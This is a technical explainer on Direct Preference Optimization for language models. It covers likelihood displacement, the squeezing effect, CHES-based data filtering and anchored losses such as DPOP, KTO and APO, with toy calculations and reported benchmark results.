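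$$P_{\text{true}}(y) = \text{avg}_{y'}\,P(y \succ y' \mid x), \qquad P_{\text{model}}(y) = \text{avg}_{y'}\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - \hat r_\theta(x,y')\big)$$

The true win rate of a response y is how often the judge prefers it. The implied win rate is how often the judge would prefer it if the implicit rewards were right. According to the theorem, a small DPO step makes y more likely if its true win rate exceeds the implied one, and less likely if it is lower. The change is larger when the two rates are further apart and when y appears more often in the data.

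All implicit rewards start at zero, so every implied win rate starts at 50%. If an 8 is compared only with 6s and the judge is always right, the 8 wins every comparison, and training pushes its implied win rate toward 100%. The rate never reaches 100%, so the push never ends. If the judge prefers the 8 only three times out of four, the push ends when the implied rate reaches 75%. At that point u is log 3, or about 1.1. With β at 0.1, each logit in the toy example would have moved by about 5.5, far past both of the peaks above.

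The model's own 9 appears in neither win rate because nobody compared it with anything. In the toy model, its probability falls from 0.90 to 0.80, which contradicts the theorem's further claim that a response absent from the data keeps its probability. The proof treats each response's log-ratio as free to move independently, ignoring the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. In the toy model, the win-rate rule exactly predicts the direction in which each logit moves, and the softmax then determines the probabilities.

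Adding the 9 to the data changes the outcome, although the 8-over-6 pairs are labeled correctly in both datasets. Suppose half the comparisons are 9 over 8 and half are 8 over 6. The 8 is the chosen response in half of its comparisons, so its logit doesn't move at the first step, while the 9's goes up and the 6's goes down. If those two logits shift by +1 and −1, mean quality rises from 8.86 to 8.96.

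Kim and colleagues also show that the loss determines little about responses outside the data. A policy can multiply the probabilities of all the responses in the data by a common factor, distribute the remaining probability among other responses in any way, and keep the same loss. In the toy model after a shift of 1, the loss depends only on the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's, which is about 30. A policy with that ratio can give the 9 a probability of 0.99, for a mean quality of 8.99, or a probability of 0.10, for a mean quality of 8.04.

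They conclude that developers should put better responses into the data and update it as the model improves. They support this partly with a simplified linear model, in which they calculate the effect of replacing one response in each pair with the best of several samples. The advantage is greatest when the model is far from the correct answer. When the model is already close, the loss curves less sharply than with ordinary sampling, which they say makes optimization harder. The case for better samples is therefore less clear for the strong models that most need an alternative to old data.

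They also tested the idea on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using UltraFeedback. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 new responses, and a reward model picked the best response from among these 16 and the original chosen response. DPO with the improved chosen responses beat ordinary DPO on 52.7% of held-out prompts. After a second round, which used samples from the newly trained model, it won on 58.6%.

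The same reward model selected the training responses and picked the winners in the evaluation, which favours the improved data. Other benchmarks showed no such gain. After the second round, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 77.0%, against 80.5% for ordinary DPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, it was 68.6%, against 76.2%. Kim and colleagues see no consistent sign that the model learned to exploit the reward model, but the gap of more than seven points on IFEval is probably too large to be a minor fluctuation.

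### Shared parameters

A language model uses the same parameters for all responses instead of a separate logit for each one. An update that raises the probability of one response therefore also changes the probabilities of others, including many that are not in the data.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows how much this can matter, using an example with three responses whose rewards are 3, 2 and 1. The model has a single parameter θ and starts by giving all three responses equal probability. Raising θ makes the response with reward 2 more likely and the response with reward 3 less likely, while the logit of the response with reward 1 stays fixed. Most pairs in the data compare the responses with rewards 2 and 1.

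To widen the gap in those pairs, DPO has to raise θ, which makes the best response less likely. If training widens the log-probability gap by 1, the probability of the best response falls from 33% to 9%, and the mean reward falls from 2 to 1.85. If each response had its own logit, raising the chosen one by 0.5 and lowering the rejected one by 0.5 would have produced the same gap and loss but increased the mean reward to 2.12.

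More data would not help, because Gopalan and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimization. Changing the mix of pairs would help, since if most comparisons were between the 3 and the 2, DPO would lower θ and the model would improve. The example is contrived, with far fewer parameters than the responses need, but real models also have far fewer parameters than possible responses.

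Sharing matters even more because long off-policy responses have tiny probabilities. If a model gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of one half on average, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. Both terms in the small-step rule contain the probability of a response, so both are practically zero at that level. Raising the probability to even 1% would require increasing the log-probability by 134. With β at 0.1, the weight σ(−u) would be close to zero long before then.

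DPO on such pairs will therefore rarely make the model write the chosen response word for word, and the model would never have written the rejected response anyway. Most of the benefit or harm comes from how the training generalizes to the responses the model does write. The toy example is still useful if each of its three responses stands for a kind of answer, but then the size of the shifts depends on which answers the model treats as similar. If the model generalizes from the difference in quality, it may even learn to write better responses than its current 9s.

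An experiment by Kim and colleagues shows this spread. They took 64 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and added a lightly reworded version of the chosen response and an unrelated response to each. After one gradient step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as the theorem predicts. The reworded version also became more likely, though it was not in the training data, while the likelihood of the unrelated response barely changed. When they instead took one step on all the pairs together, many of the chosen responses became less likely, which they attribute to interference between similar responses in different pairs.

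## Why does the probability of chosen responses often fall, and when is that harmful?

DPO can lower its loss over training while making both the chosen and the rejected response less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

When the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability, other responses must gain it. Razin and colleagues call displacement *benign* if the responses that gain are as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases of it, and *catastrophic* if they are substantially worse.

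### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to having many pairs or long responses, or to the fine-tuning before DPO. Razin and colleagues found it in a setting with almost none of these factors. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to indicate with a single token whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models on the chosen tokens, then did ten DPO runs, each on a different randomly picked prompt. The table shows the largest drop in the chosen token's probability from its starting value, averaged over the ten runs.

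| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | other forms of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "Yes" |
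| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to harmless variants, such as "Yes" with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, some of the probability often went to tokens with the opposite meaning. The same happened in models trained without the initial fine-tuning.

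### How the opposite answer gains

The toy example with three responses can't reproduce this. Each of its responses has its own logit, so a DPO step on a single pair always makes the chosen response more likely. A real model calculates its logits from shared quantities. It turns the prompt and the text so far into a long list of numbers, the *hidden embedding* h, and it stores another list for every token z in its vocabulary, the *unembedding* W_z. The token's logit is the inner product of the two. If a DPO step of size s changes only h, it moves h towards W_c − W_r, the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected one's. The logit of any token z then changes by

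$$\Delta(\text{logit of } z) = s\; W_z \cdot (W_c - W_r)$$

An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Each unembedding has two entries, the first for how negative the word is and the second for how mild it is. "No" is at (2, 1), "Never" at (3, 0) and "Yes" at (−2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1), which points towards mildness and away from negativity. A step of size 1 in this direction lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 3, but raises that of "Yes" by 3.

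Half that step changes the probability of "No" from 85% to 68%, "Never" from 10% to 3%, and "Yes" from 5% to 29%. The loss has fallen because the ratio of the chosen token's probability to the rejected token's has risen, but the probability that both lost has gone to "Yes", the opposite answer. This happens because subtracting "Never" from "No" cancels what the two have in common, which here was most of what made "No" right.

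### A score for similar pairs

With longer responses, the hidden embeddings also differ from position to position. Razin and colleagues analyse this case by treating the embeddings as numbers that training can adjust freely, and they derive a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_c be the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions in the chosen response, and H_r the same sum for the rejected response:

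$$\text{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

The CHES score is the overlap between the embeddings of the two responses minus the overlap of the chosen response's embedding with itself. It has the same form as the small-step rule from Yuan and colleagues, in which the chosen response becomes less likely when g_c · g_r exceeds ‖g_c‖². Because the score uses embeddings instead of gradients, a developer can calculate it by running the model over the data once, without training.

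To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues took sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from five levels of the ranking and ran DPO on each set separately. The higher the scores in a set, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, and in the sets with the lowest scores it rose. Two other measures of similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the overlap of the final hidden embeddings, didn't predict the fall. Because almost all inner products between embeddings are positive in current models, a long rejected response raises the raw CHES score whatever its content. The researchers therefore filtered data with a version that corrects for length.

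### Training a model to refuse, and getting the opposite

The clearest harm appeared in an experiment on safety training. Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and sampled two responses to each from the model being trained. A judge model ranked refusals above other responses, and a reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs was meant only to make the model refuse more often, but on the training prompts the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The falls on held-out prompts were similar.

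Both models already refused most of the time, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. Such a pair is similar to one that prefers "No" to "Never". Training only on the pairs with two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on the pairs with two non-refusals.

The researchers then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, and DPO on these raised the refusal rate. Training on all the pairs with an added SFT term, which directly rewards the chosen response's probability, also prevented the fall but raised refusals less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but keeping more made the refusal rate drop again.

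All the pairs in the original dataset were on-policy, so using the model's own responses did not prevent displacement. DPO did make the chosen responses more likely on a different set of pairs, written by a mix of other models and labelled by people, and the refusal rate didn't fall sharply.

### The squeezing effect

A different weakness of pairs written by other models is that both responses may be very unlikely under the model being trained. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, show that lowering the probability of an already unlikely output shifts probability to the model's most likely output. They call this the *squeezing effect*.

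This effect follows from how a model turns logits into probabilities. A gradient step of size s that lowers the log-probability of a rejected token r reduces its logit by s(1 − p_r) and raises the logit of every other token j by s p_j, so the most likely of those other tokens gets the largest increase. The table shows one such step, with s = 1, for a vocabulary of four tokens with invented probabilities.

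| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.957 | 0.886 |
| B | 0.060 | 0.028 | 0.069 |
| C | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.034 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Pushing down D lowers its probability by only 0.008 but raises A's by 0.057. Most of A's gain comes from B and C, which lose more than half their probability even though they are unrelated to the rejected response. Pushing down A instead raises the probability of all the alternatives.

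DPO also pushes up the probability of the chosen response, and where both responses follow the same text, the side effects on other tokens cancel. Once the responses diverge, the model predicts their next tokens from different contexts, so the upward push no longer cancels the side effects of the downward push in the rejected response's context. Those effects can also spread to other text through the shared parameters.

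Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or a similar dataset by Anthropic. During DPO, the log-probabilities of the chosen responses, the rejected responses and reworded versions of both all fell. To find out where the probability had gone, they measured the probability of the model's most likely token at every position in each chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data). The log-probability of the chosen responses had risen more slowly during supervised fine-tuning, from −130 to −90.

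Squeezing could improve a model whose most likely answer is its best one. But squeezing acts on individual tokens, and a sequence of the most likely tokens isn't necessarily a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing may be why some models start to repeat phrases after preference training. If the model's most likely output is a mistake, squeezing would also make that mistake more likely.

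Their remedy is to fine-tune on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, which makes the rejected ones less unlikely. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model beat one with ordinary fine-tuning in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. Before DPO, the extra training had made the model slightly worse, with a 47% win rate under both judges. The remedy suits models that are no better than their data. A model that already outperforms the chosen responses would first have to learn to imitate them, along with the even worse rejected ones.

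Later work finds the same trigger for squeezing but explains the cause differently. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, a 2025 paper on models that process images as well as text, finds squeezing when the rejected response is an "easy negative", for which the loss is already small but training still pushes the response's probability down strongly. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply and proposes an optimizer that avoids them.

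### The 3D-properties

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, describe a similar decline in three stages. The rejected response's probability drops drastically, DPO degrades into merely suppressing it, and probability disperses to responses outside the data. Their explanation starts from how sensitive the loss is to each probability:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_r}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_c} = -\frac{\pi_c}{\pi_r}$$

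If the chosen response is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to a given change in the rejected response's probability as to the same change in the chosen response's. As π_r, the rejected response's probability, approaches zero, the gradient for the rejected response grows without limit and the gradient for the chosen response vanishes.

The imbalance looks larger than it is because it is measured in raw probability. DPO compares log-probabilities, and with respect to these the two gradients are always equal in size, and both shrink as the gap widens. Yan and colleagues themselves find that the gradients for single tokens are similar in size. The formula alone therefore can't explain why the probability of chosen responses falls. Yan and colleagues also point out that the two responses often share tokens and patterns, so lowering the probability of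 one lowers the other's too. This explanation fits the evidence from embeddings better.

They compared data sources by training two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems. The chosen responses came from Baichuan2-33B or from the dataset's solutions, and the rejected responses came from Baichuan2-33B or from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each score is the percentage of answers to which GPT-4 gave full marks.

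| Chosen responses | Rejected responses | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Dataset solutions | Baichuan2-33B | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Dataset solutions | Qwen | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Both models did best with on-policy pairs, which also made the probability of the rejected responses fall most slowly. Rejected responses from Qwen harmed the 13B model most, as we would expect from squeezing. But the 33B model did second best when neither response was its own, which we would not expect from either squeezing or the 3D-properties. The 13B results are also harder to interpret than they seem, because that model's "on-policy" pairs came from the larger and stronger 33B model, so it never trained on its own responses.

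### If the model's own answers are better, is a fall desirable?

If a model usually writes 9s, making a chosen 8 less likely can raise or lower mean quality, depending on what the model writes instead. The toy model starts with probabilities of 0.90 for its own 9, 0.08 for the chosen 8 and 0.02 for the rejected 6. If training halves the chosen response's probability to 0.04 and cuts the rejected one's to 0.005, it frees 0.055. If all of that goes to the 9, mean quality rises from 8.86 to 8.95. If it goes to a new kind of answer of quality 2, mean quality falls to 8.56. The break-even quality is about 7.5, which is the average quality of the chosen and rejected responses, weighted by how much probability each lost. The DPO loss is the same wherever the freed probability goes.

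Displacement is usually defined as benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one. That standard is too low when the chosen response is worse than the model's own answers. For example, if the chosen response scores 8 out of 10, a shift in probability from responses that score 9 to others that score 8 would count as benign, even though it makes the model worse.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove a theorem that covers a model with better answers than the chosen one. They show that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective than the usual one, which penalises drift only on the responses in the dataset. Let r be the reward of a response in the dataset and r_max the highest reward of any response outside it. If r_max is at least as high as every reward in the dataset, the best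 solution to the weaker objective is

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{r - r_{\max}}{\beta} - 1\right)$$

The probability of a chosen response falls to 1/e, or about 37%, of its starting value if the response is exactly as good as the best alternative, and further if it is worse. Pipano and colleagues consider the condition mild because a pair contains only two of all the possible responses. A model that writes better answers than the chosen one meets it.

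In this ideal solution, the fall is desirable because the freed probability goes to the best response outside the data. But Kim and colleagues showed that the loss developers minimise in practice doesn't determine which outside responses gain probability. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect a fall, but not to expect that the 9s will benefit from it.

### What happens when researchers prevent the fall

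Pipano and colleagues traced the fall to the way DPO measures drift. The standard measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is an f-divergence, which applies some function f to the ratio t = π/π_ref. Its function, f(t) = t log t, is lowest at t = 1/e, which is where the 37% comes from. They prove that a loss can resist displacement only if f is lowest at t = 1 or above, and they chose f(t) = (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. The resulting method, SquaredPO, amounts to DPO with β divided by t, so the penalty grows as a response becomes rarer.

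They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the starting model.

| Win rate against the starting model | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |
| SquaredPO | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

Of the chosen summaries that became less likely in the first epoch of DPO, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three. With SquaredPO only 4.21% did, though the chosen summaries still became somewhat less likely overall. SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training but hardly improved the model. DPO's win rate after one epoch was slightly higher than SquaredPO's, within the margin of error. The starting model may already have written summaries about as good as the chosen ones, which would explain why neither method gained much. If so, DPO's later epochs show that making mediocre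 responses less likely doesn't necessarily lead to better ones, though other effects of overtraining could also have contributed to the damage.

Preventing the fall can also reduce performance. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat.

| Method | Win rate |
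|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.7% |
| DPO | 9.4% |
| DPO on the 90% of pairs selected by CHES score | 8.1% |
| DPO on the 50% of pairs selected by CHES score | 6.2% |
| Three losses that hold up the chosen response's probability | 4.3% to 4.6% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% |

Every established remedy for displacement did worse than plain DPO. Razin and colleagues had suggested that displacement may often be benign in general chat, because DPO works well there. UltraFeedback's chosen responses may also have been poor examples to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning on all of them reduced the win rate to 0.3%, so a loss that keeps their probability high might do harm for the same reason.

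MixDPO, Pang and colleagues' method, complicates that explanation. It applies DPO to pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5 points, then fine-tunes on the chosen responses of the remaining 7,387 pairs. This limited imitation at the end evidently helped on this benchmark, but on Arena-Hard, which has more difficult prompts, MixDPO scored 16.6% and plain DPO 20.4%. A small gap in ratings also doesn't reliably indicate that two responses are similar. In UltraFeedback, pairs with closer ratings tended to have embeddings that were further apart, so filtering by ratings and filtering by CHES scores may remove quite different pairs.

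*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ComPO, a method that keeps the difficult pairs but doesn't use a gradient on them. A pair is difficult if the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses differ by at most 3. After ordinary DPO on the other pairs, ComPO makes at least 1,600 small random changes to the model's output layer. It checks whether each change makes the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, then combines the results into one update.

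For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 32.6% with DPO on all pairs, 32.9% with DPO when the difficult pairs were left out, and 35.8% after ComPO. Mistral-7B-Instruct also improved on that test, from 24.1% with DPO to 26.2% after ComPO, but its Arena-Hard score dropped from 14.4% to 10.5%. In repeated trials on single pairs, the chosen response never became less likely, but the changes were tiny. In the Llama example, the largest increase in its log-probability was from −46.761 to −46.728. ComPO is also designed to make the chosen response more likely in every pair, including those where the model could already write a better one.

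Weakening the push against rejected responses may also have a drawback. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds signs that this push helps DPO generalise beyond its training data better than supervised fine-tuning does, although the push had an ambiguous effect on win rates.

### What to measure

A fall in the probability of chosen responses doesn't alone show whether the model is getting worse. The size of the fall is also hard to interpret. If the log-probability of a 400-token response drops by 20, the response becomes about 500 million times less likely, but each token becomes only about 5% less likely on average. The drop in this one response frees almost no probability for others. The harm depends on whether similar responses have also become rarer, and on what has replaced them.

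Tracking the model's own answers seems the obvious alternative, but their average is misleading. For fresh responses sampled from the reference model,

$$\text{avg}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\, \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = -\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

Whenever training changes the model, the average log-probability of its old answers falls, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative. This happens even if every change is an improvement, so a developer has to separate the answers by quality to tell whether the fall is harmful. One way is to sample eight answers to each of a few hundred held-out prompts before training, score them, and check after training whether the better answers to each prompt have lost less log-probability than the worse ones.

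That check covers only the kinds of responses the model wrote before training. In the refusal experiment, the harm came from answers that had been less common before training. Finding such answers requires sampling from the trained model, then having a judge compare the new samples with the old ones or, where the categories are clear, counting the answers in each. The model also needs to be sampled at several points during training. In the summary experiment, the chosen summaries' probability fell throughout, while DPO's win rate was just above 50% after one epoch and well below 50% after two.

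## Can the loss take account of how good the chosen response is?

The DPO loss determines only how the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses change relative to each other. An *anchored objective* also specifies whether the chosen response, the rejected response or both should become more or less likely. Most make the chosen response more likely, but one, meant for models that already write better answers than the data contains, makes it less likely.

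### Holding the chosen response up

DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a penalty to DPO that applies only when the chosen response has become less likely than it was before training. Writing r̂_c and r̂_r for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_c - \hat r_r - \alpha\,\max(0, -\hat r_c)\big)$$

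According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues set the weight α between 5 and 500. While the chosen response is more probable than it was at the start, the penalty is zero and DPOP is the same as ordinary DPO. If the chosen response becomes less probable than it was at the start, the expression in brackets becomes (1 + α)r̂_c − r̂_r, so the chosen response counts 1 + α times as much as the rejected one.

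This correction is strong enough that it can raise the rejected response even more than the chosen one when the two have a lot in common. In the earlier invented pair, ‖g_c‖² = 4, ‖g_r‖² = 9 and g_c · g_r = 5, so a DPO step changes the chosen response's log-probability by −1 and the rejected response's by −4. Once the chosen response is below its starting log-probability, a DPOP step with α = 5 changes them by 6 × 4 − 5 = +19 and 6 × 5 − 9 = +21.

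A cruder method adds −λ log π(y_c), the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, as Xu and colleagues did for translation. The gradient of this term with respect to the chosen response's log-probability is always −λ, so the term keeps pushing that probability up however likely the response already is.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, used a term that weakens gradually. Their models answer questions about images, and their anchor is

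$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log\sigma(\hat r_c - \delta)$$

with δ normally set to 0. The upward push fades as the chosen response becomes more likely and strengthens if it becomes less likely. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 pairs and had GPT-4 score its answers from 0 to 6 on a test of how often models describe things that are not in the picture. DPO scored 2.28, and DPO with the anchor 2.36. A second addition, which teaches the model to prefer its answer given the full image over the same answer given a small crop, scored 2.50 without the anchor and 2.96 with it. The anchor did little alone and a good deal in combination.

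Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) contains an upward push by design. In its original form it needs only single responses with a label of good or bad. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues wrote a version for pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO-pair}} = -\sigma(\hat r_c - \beta\,\text{KL}) - \sigma(\beta\,\text{KL} - \hat r_r)$$

The KL divergence from the reference model is never negative, so the loss pushes the chosen response's implicit reward above a threshold that is zero or higher. The rejected response's reward only has to be below the threshold, so it may still be positive.

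An upward anchor, a loss term that rewards raising the chosen response's probability up to a limit, can stabilize a training run that would otherwise break down. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), a paper about teaching models new words, describes early DPO experiments in which both the chosen and rejected responses lost probability and the generated text degenerated. Adding an upward anchor made training much more stable.

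### Is the chosen response worth copying?

The case for an upward anchor depends on the quality of the chosen responses. Wang and colleagues write that a fall in their likelihood can hurt because they "are often of high quality". If the chosen response scores 8 and the model's own responses usually score 9, every loss described above pulls the model towards the worse response.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues use this dependence on the model to explain why, as KTO's inventors reported, KTO works well without supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses first, whereas DPO benefits from it. KTO already makes the chosen responses more likely, so it needs the fine-tuning less. Making them more likely helps only when they are better than what the model writes.

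Preventing the chosen response's probability from falling also doesn't correct errors that occur when that probability is already rising. In Gopalan and colleagues' single-parameter example, DPOP lowered the average reward, as DPO did, because its penalty stays at zero while the middling response becomes more likely relative to the best one.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) introduces a method, also abbreviated DPOP, that penalizes the answer the reference model gives when it always picks the most likely token. This raised length-controlled win rates above those of DPO for versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. But the method assumes that the penalized answer is worse than the chosen response. If the model's most likely answer is a 9 and the chosen responses are 8s, the penalty would make the best available answer less likely.

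### Two losses for two situations

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed anchored preference optimization (APO), a family of losses from which the developer picks according to how the data compares with the model. They tested two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(\hat r_c) + \sigma(\hat r_r)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(\hat r_c) - \sigma(\hat r_c - \hat r_r)$$

APO-zero rewards raising the log-probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one, which suits chosen responses that are better than the model's own. APO-down is meant for a model that outperforms the chosen responses. It rewards lowering the log-probability of both responses, with a larger drop for the rejected one.

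The gradients show how each loss gets there. The slope of σ is σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is 1/4 at z = 0 and shrinks towards zero on either side. With u for r̂_c − r̂_r, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\beta\,\big[\sigma'(\hat r_c)\,g_c - \sigma'(\hat r_r)\,g_r\big]$$

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \beta\,\big[\big(\sigma'(\hat r_c) - \sigma'(u)\big)\,g_c + \sigma'(u)\,g_r\big]$$

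At the start of training, both implicit rewards and u are zero, so APO-zero's gradient is −(β/4)(g_c − g_r), half of DPO's. Its first step therefore goes in the same direction as DPO's. If the two responses overlap enough, that step also makes the chosen response less likely, despite the anchor.

Later in training, DPO still gives both responses the same weight, but APO-zero reduces the weight on each response as its implicit reward moves away from its starting value. If the rejected response's implicit reward has dropped to −3 and the chosen one's has risen to 0.5, the weights are 0.045 and 0.235. APO-zero then pushes about five times as hard on the chosen response, so further training mostly raises it. Paired KTO begins in the same way, because its loss equals APO-zero's minus 1 when KL is zero.

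For APO-down, the initial weight on the chosen response is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, so at first the loss pushes down only the rejected response. As the gap between their implicit rewards widens, the loss starts to push down the chosen response too. The table shows both downward pushes while the chosen response's implicit reward is still zero.

| Gap u | Push on chosen | Push on rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
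| 1 | 0.053 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.145 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 0.205 | 0.045 |

Beyond a gap of about 1.8, APO-down pushes the chosen response down harder than the rejected one. But the weight on the chosen response returns to zero when r̂_c = −u, that is, when its log-probability has fallen half as far as the rejected response's. If it falls further, the loss pushes it back up.

The earlier toy model, which usually writes a response of quality 9, shows why this could help a strong model. APO-zero's first step is the same as the DPO step that lowered the model's mean quality from 8.86 to 8.79. An APO-down step with the same weight on the rejected response raises mean quality to 8.95. It changes the logits of the model's usual 9, the chosen 8 and the rejected 6 by +0.90, +0.08 and −0.98, so their probabilities become 0.959, 0.038 and 0.003.

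Here the squeezing effect helps the model. APO-down does not use the 9, so the gain depends on the model's most likely answer also being its best.

### The Llama experiment

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They built four data sets from these prompts, each with 29,000 to 32,000 pairs after filtering.

| Data set | Chosen response | Rejected response |
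|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | Better of two existing UltraFeedback responses | The other one |
| On-policy | Better of two Llama responses, as judged by GPT-4-turbo | The other one |
| CLAIR | GPT-4-turbo's revision of a Llama response | The original Llama response |
| Stronger preferred | GPT-4-turbo's own answer | A Llama response |

In the off-policy set, most chosen responses come from models weaker than Llama. For CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions), GPT-4-turbo revised Llama's answers, with instructions to improve them as little as possible and copy everything that needed no correction. In one example, Llama counts two Parisian restaurants in a table that lists three. GPT-4-turbo corrects the number and keeps the outline of the answer.

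The researchers trained Llama on each data set with five objectives: DPO, paired KTO, APO-zero, APO-down and supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Each run lasted 18 epochs, with β set to 0.1 for every preference loss, and they tested the model after each epoch. Their main benchmark was MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. They used the June and August 2024 versions, which contain different questions. Before this training, Llama scored 41.45% on the June version and 40.5% on the August version.

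The next table covers the off-policy data. It gives the change in percentage points for the best of the 18 checkpoints and for their mean, followed by the change in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Objective | June best | June mean | August best | August mean | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APO-down | +2.70 | +0.64 | +4.80 | +3.52 | +2.40 |
| DPO | +1.10 | −0.74 | +4.30 | +2.85 | +2.94 |
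| APO-zero | +0.80 | −1.99 | +4.65 | +1.26 | −2.42 |
| Paired KTO | −1.00 | −2.89 | +4.05 | +1.18 | −5.69 |
| SFT | −1.95 | −1.63 | +2.85 | +0.42 | −22.29 |

APO-down had the best MixEval-Hard scores, as the theory predicts when the chosen responses are worse than the model's own. The order changed with the other data sets. These are the June results, with the best checkpoint first and the mean second.

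| Objective | On-policy | CLAIR | Stronger preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| APO-down | +3.65 / +1.60 | −1.05 / −5.22 | −6.50 / −12.51 |
| DPO | +4.00 / +0.56 | +0.55 / −1.68 | −5.00 / −6.94 |
| APO-zero | +4.65 / +0.02 | +7.65 / +2.93 | −1.70 / −2.72 |
| Paired KTO | +2.45 / −0.51 | +2.15 / +0.79 | −1.20 / −5.21 |
| SFT | +0.65 / −0.91 | +0.65 / −0.91 | +2.45 / +0.49 |

Training on CLAIR pairs with APO-zero improved the model by 7.65 points, the largest gain in the experiment, and closed 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4-turbo. With APO-down, the model was worse at every checkpoint than before training. In the CLAIR pairs, the rejected response is Llama's own answer and the chosen one is a close copy with the mistakes removed. Lowering the probability of both, as APO-down does, would move the model away from its usual answers without moving it towards the improved ones.

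The researchers also tracked implicit rewards on 100 held-out pairs from each data set. APO-zero consistently produced the highest rewards for both responses and APO-down the lowest. DPO behaved like APO-zero at first, which fits their shared first step, then like APO-down for the rest of training.

### How strong is this evidence?

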